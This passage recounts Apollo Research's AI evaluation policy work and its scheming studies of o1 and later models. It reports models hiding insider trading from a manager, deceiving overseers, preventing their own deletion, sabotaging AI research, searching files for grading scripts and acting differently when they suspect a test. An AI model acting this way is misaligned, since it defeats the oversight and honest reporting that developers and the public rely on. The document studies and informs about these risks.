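Apollo Research first took these ideas to NIST, the US standards agency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write guidance on testing, and the agency asked the public for advice that December. Because few authoritative definitions existed, Apollo began its reply with those from its starter guide. It described evals as one part of auditing, which also checks how a company governs itself and whether it follows the rules.

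Apollo then described an evaluation in six steps. The main example was its own 2023 experiment, in which a language model acting as a stock trader under pressure traded on inside information and hid this from its manager.

1. Evaluators define the behaviour and explain how it could cause harm. Outside experts should criticise the definition before testing starts.
2. They build varied scenarios that have only that behaviour in common. A test of violent language, for instance, should include cases without negative emotion, or it may end up measuring negativity.
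3. They check robustness by repeating the test and changing one thing at a time, including the wording of the prompt.
4. They interpret the results and look for other explanations. Apollo had given the trading model a private scratchpad for its reasoning and worried that this might encourage it to play a deceptive character. It therefore ran the test again without the scratchpad.
5. They report to whoever commissioned the work, and perhaps to a government agency if publication could help someone misuse the findings.
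6. They invite outside criticism when publication is safe. Feedback on the trading experiment had led Apollo to rerun part of it.

Apollo also wanted red-teamers to be independent, which it defined as neither employed by the developer nor otherwise beholden to it. If developers know how the testers work, they may train the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. Gal gave the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution until the test was over. Apollo's example was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes led investigators to criticise how much safety checking regulators had in effect left to the manufacturer. Apollo later relied on developers for fees and access, which fits poorly with its definition of independence.

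Apollo's most original proposal was to check the work of evaluators. It suggested that a government agency, perhaps NIST, collect reports of harms and near misses from AI systems in use, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. If a model passed its tests but then caused harm, the agency could ask what the tests had missed. Apollo also wanted evaluators to be required to have accreditation, like the bodies that approve medical devices for sale in the EU.

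President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the American process that Apollo was advising lost its original mandate.

### Singapore, the UN and five policy positions

Apollo Research also answered requests for advice from Singapore's media and technology regulator, together with its AI Verify testing programme, and from the UN's advisory body on AI. The UN submission supplied one of the five positions in Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions*, a summary of its advice to governments in 2024:

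- Evals alone can't establish that a system is safe, so governments should require several layers of protection.
- Developers should test a system throughout its life, including before they use it internally, and reassess it when it gains new tools or other ways to affect the world.
- Governments should compare test results with later incidents, and drop evals or evaluators that prove ineffective.
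- Third-party evaluation should become a profession, with a code of conduct, shared methods and eventually certification.
- Countries should share information about growing AI capabilities and agree on clearer "red lines", so that they can respond together to serious threats.

The third of these would expose established evaluators such as Apollo to much more scrutiny. The fourth would help them, since certification tends to favour organisations with a track record. The last came from the UN submission. Apollo thought that international monitoring could eventually inform treaties or cross-border licensing.

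### Europe

The EU offered the best chance to turn such advice into rules. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but leaves much of the detail to other documents. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) noted in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that the Act uses "evaluation" in two senses, for measuring a model's capabilities and for finding its risks. A Code of Practice was to explain how developers could comply.

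In its first year, Apollo approached the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and later met some of its staff. By December 2024, it was taking part in the Code process and contributing to JTC-21, the committee that writes European technical standards for the Act. It had also published an opinion article about evaluations and the Act's compliance deadline in Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet.

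Apollo's influence on the Code is hard to judge. The AI Office consulted about 1,000 stakeholders, according to CEPA's *Europe’s AI Act Stumbles Out of the Gate*, and gave them ten days to comment on the first draft. Independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* says its research informed its input to the Code but does not claim credit for any provision. Others wanted similar things. The European think tank interface, for example, also called for an accreditation scheme for evaluators.

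The Code came out in July 2025, about three months late. It is voluntary, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. The Code's rules on outside testing come closest to what Apollo wanted. In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement for external evaluations of some models. The final text exempts developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators, which Apollo had warned about, can excuse a company from outside testing.

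The Code did less to settle what counts as a good evaluation. In late 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* noted that the EU required evaluations but had no quality standards for them, and proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The first three closely resemble Apollo's questions from January. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, the problem remained after the Code because methods were still changing faster than formal standards. Evaluators have made some progress on standards for themselves. An industry forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for their independence, access and transparency, and the AI Office has published a report on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

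Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. These powers were already in the Act when it took effect in 2024, before work on the Code began, so they did not result from Apollo's part in that work. They also leave the central problem of Apollo's first essay unsolved. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of these choices, to make companies' decisions visible without dictating them.

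### How much access evaluators need

In its 2024 reply to NIST, Apollo said that testers could often do exploratory work by sending prompts to a model, as ordinary customers do. For other tests, they would need to train the model further, compare models of different sizes, or use a version without safeguards. Safeguards make it hard to tell whether a model can't do something or is refusing to do it.

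In May 2026 Apollo asked for much more, arguing that evaluators needed "white-box" access to a model's internals because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without saying so in their written reasoning (Apollo Research, 2026).

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* extended Apollo's 2024 position that testing should start before internal use, arguing that outside testers should have the same access as employees. Until recently, testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company might have been using it internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and how staff respond to warning signs, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

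Leading AI companies committed that month to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they would achieve little if evaluators lacked resources or if companies ignored their findings. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, and that the assessments be public.

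These arrangements still depend on the companies' consent. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a legal right to evaluate particular models and to appoint independent experts to do so, but it does not provide a permanent place inside a company. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, and the AI Office has sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations.

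## Testing OpenAI's o1 models and the December scheming paper

Apollo's best-known work of 2024 was testing OpenAI's o1-preview and then the full o1 shortly before their release, using the older kind of access. This account draws on Apollo's updates, press reports and later commentary.

### From o1-preview to o1

OpenAI designed the o1 models to reason in writing before they answer. This written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, mattered to Apollo because a model that plans to deceive someone may write the plan there.

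*Scheming research*, Apollo Research's dated list of its work, gives GPT-4o in August 2024 as its first test of an OpenAI model. Apollo tested the model for scheming ability, self-awareness and "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe. GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when it answered questions but poorly when it had to act on those beliefs. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

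The results for o1-preview followed on 12 September. Apollo found that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple in-context scheming. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s Strawberry “Thought Process” Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users* that Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe through such scheming. But Apollo recommended basic monitoring of the chain of thought once the next generation of models did high-stakes work such as automated AI research.

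In November, Apollo Research said it had struggled to draw clear lessons from the o1-preview results or turn them into concrete advice for OpenAI. It gave three reasons. Researchers had only begun to define what level of a dangerous ability is unacceptable. Even with a clear threshold, the evidence might be too limited or ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed it. Apollo also worried that it had not brought out everything the model could do.

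OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, and Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* the same day. Apollo had tested six leading models and found several capable of in-context scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal.

This claim avoids most of the problems Apollo had described a month earlier. Showing that a model can scheme at all requires no threshold, and failing to bring out a model's full abilities would only have understated the result. But the claim is less useful to a developer deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Tests of the underlying skills don't settle that question either. Apollo later reported that its "precursor" evals had limited power to predict how models did on its in-context scheming evals.

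### What a test before release can establish

Like any red-teaming, a test before release can prove that a behaviour exists in the version tested, but not how common it is or whether other versions share it.

Government tests of o1 also had limits. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested its cyber, biological and software skills during a limited period before release. The version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, made no claims about other versions and called their findings preliminary. Compared with the best comparison model, o1 scored 10 percentage points higher on the American institute's cybersecurity challenges but 10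 points lower on the British institute's apprentice-level ones.

The version problem drew public complaint after OpenAI published a system card, its safety report on the model, in which o1 often did worse than o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier version of o1, which was worse at following instructions. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Mowshowitz argued that this defeated the purpose of the card, because OpenAI had labelled a weaker model "o1" and then released a stronger one. He asked the company which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

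Mowshowitz made an exception for the outside testers' reports. He called Apollo's findings very good work, but more of general interest than useful as a guide to o1 in particular. That seems right. If an early version of o1 could scheme, models of that generation could too, whatever OpenAI changed afterwards. But someone deciding whether to release o1 would need to know much more about the final version.

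Outside testers' access to final versions has since improved. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its later model o3 received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Other tests still covered versions slightly different from the released ones, including Apollo's tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and near-final versions of two OpenAI models in early 2026. An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

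### What the finding changed

The December result mattered most for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In another 2024 paper, Apollo had set out three arguments a developer might make about scheming:

- **Inability to scheme:** the model isn't capable of scheming.
- **Inability to do harm:** the model might scheme, but it couldn't cause serious harm by doing so.
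- **Control:** the developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model schemed as well as it could.

The first argument is the simplest, because a developer who can prove it doesn't need to study the model's motives or test any safeguards. Until about November 2024, Apollo had mainly built evals to support it. In December, Apollo concluded that the argument no longer held in general, and recommended that developers monitor the chains of thought of their most capable models for evidence of scheming. A developer could presumably still make the argument for a particular weak model, but would have to show it by testing.

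Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn wrote that scheming ability "can't be meaningfully disentangled from general capabilities", so developers could not expect to remove it and keep the rest of the model's usefulness.

The second argument had little evidence behind it at the time. Apollo thought o1 was not a good enough agent to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but *OpenAI's o1 Has Some Scheming Issues* quotes an OpenAI statement that this view was subjective and that Apollo had not designed its tests to assess that risk directly. Apollo therefore planned to spend the first half of 2025 on evals for harm, testing, for example, whether a model could train a hidden backdoor into another AI system or steer a safety researcher's work. From about the second quarter, Apollo would move on to control, testing safeguards on the assumption that the model was a competent schemer.

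Apollo's later results suggest that the second argument is weakening too. In November and December 2025, it still judged two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research and outperformed the human baselines. For GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Apollo instead said it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the comparison models, which is reassuring only to people who already consider those models safe enough.

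Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told TIME that models in real use would produce too much chain-of-thought reasoning for people to monitor effectively. OpenAI was also concerned that the reasoning might not be readable or accurately reflect what the model was doing.

### The headlines

Apollo mentioned the press coverage in the opening summary of its December update, naming TIME, The Times, TechCrunch and The Information. Most of the headlines went further than the paper. TechCrunch wrote that o1 "sure tries to deceive humans a lot", and The Times focused on the model preventing its own deletion. Futurism wrote that the model "pursued survival at all costs". NDTV's *Can AI Deceive You?* (2024) said that o1 had just got caught.

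Apollo had claimed that models could scheme in tests, whereas "a lot" describes how often they do it and "at all costs" describes what they want. TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* came closest to the paper, both in its headline and in its text, which explained that Apollo was studying whether models could scheme, not how likely they were to. It also quoted Hobbhahn's caveats. He claimed that models from before 2024 had not shown this ability, but not that the scenarios were realistic or that current models could cause catastrophes this way.

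Russell called the results the closest thing he had seen to "a smoking gun". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, told TIME that such results are often fairly fragile and may shift when someone changes the prompt slightly. In his experience they are often wrong by 50% but not usually by 90%. If that is right, the finding that the models scheme is much more reliable than any figure for how often they do it.

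### Intent, role-play or obedience

The tests also don't settle why the models behaved as they did. One explanation is that they reasoned from a goal to the best way of reaching it. Hobbhahn told Wiblin in an interview that someone clever who knows you have different goals may pretend to share yours until they have what they want. On this account, scheming requires neither malice nor a survival instinct. Russell thought the logic had always been straightforward, and Mowshowitz thought the result should have surprised nobody, since Apollo had given the models goals and circumstances in which scheming could plausibly achieve them. For people who already accepted this reasoning, the main news was that models had become capable enough to act on it.

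A more sceptical explanation is that the models were following orders. Apollo had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, and perhaps they took the instruction too literally. Apollo answered in part that it had claimed only that the models were capable of scheming. It also reported that some models occasionally behaved deceptively without the strongest nudge, and suggested that in some of these cases they were pursuing a goal of being helpful acquired in training. This weakens the sceptical explanation, though Apollo inferred the goal from the models' behaviour and did not observe it directly.

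The models might also have been playing a role. A model trained on many stories about rogue AI could treat the test as another such story and act out the plot. Apollo had raised a similar concern about its 2023 experiment with a simulated stock trader. Later evidence counts against the simplest version of this idea. In a 2025 study, models acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and more often when researchers removed those mentions. A model playing a villain for its testers should act covertly more often when it suspects a test. But the study used newer models, which may have been playing a well-behaved assistant instead.

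Which explanation is right makes little difference to the inability argument, because a model that can deceive its developers to follow an instruction or act out a story still has the ability. The explanation matters much more for predicting what a model will do when nobody has pushed it towards a goal, which Apollo's 2024 tests could not settle.

### Training models not to scheme

Apollo and OpenAI next tried to reduce the behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study in which OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting. For instance, the principles forbid covert actions and require the model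 to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments, which they had built separately from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

OpenAI also measured deception in conversations that resembled ordinary use of its chatbot, in which a model might, for instance, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Training reduced deception in these conversations only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI did not fully understand the difference, but it thought one cause might be that models recognised the artificial tests, which training had made them more likely to do. If they behaved well partly because they suspected a test, the thirtyfold improvement overstates how much better they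 would behave elsewhere.

Training against scheming is hard to verify because a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it better produce the same test results. With coding errors, by contrast, developers can be fairly confident that the training worked if the errors disappear. The researchers tried to tell whether a model was hiding its scheming by reading its reasoning, and OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to its models' hidden chains of thought for the project. This method works only while models reason openly, so OpenAI urged developers not to train them in ways that would make their reasoning less transparent.

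### When models recognise a test

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 became the first model that Apollo saw spontaneously suspect it was being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) recalled in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this happened in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In an experimental model he described in the same talk, the figure rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. That model also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

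In the joint study, the team removed training examples in which the model mentioned being evaluated, but such mentions still became more common as training went on. Hobbhahn worried that any remedy might only stop models from writing down their suspicions. If a model mentions a test in 20% of cases, evaluators can't tell whether it also noticed in the other 80% without saying so.

Evaluators now also spend time making their tests believable to the models, which sometimes requires unrealistic details. One Apollo test involved a successor to o4-mini, but the model's responses rejected the idea of an "o4" or "o5" and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to change the whole scenario to match this mistake.

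In May 2026 Apollo found a higher rate of test recognition in Meta's Muse Spark model than it had seen before. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote that test recognition had already affected the results of alignment evaluations, but that researchers could still study it directly in current models.

### Testing from inside OpenAI

By autumn 2026, Apollo wanted to find out whether models tend to scheme, not just whether they can, which its 2024 tests had left open. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrowed the question to whether models ever try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo argued that developers must be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during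 internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim builds on Apollo's advice from 2024.

Testing a finished model can't support all four claims, so Apollo Research needed to work inside a developer. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, Apollo argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. When the leading companies promised outsiders more access that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access".

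The pilot that followed in November is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the plan to examine the four areas under agreed rules of access. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

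In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages or talk freely to anyone but approved staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

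Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

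In 2024, a few clear examples were enough to show that models could scheme. But to support the claim that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion, Apollo needs evidence from across the company's internal use, which a close look at part of one training run can't provide. On 5 December 2026, the talks about access were still under way.
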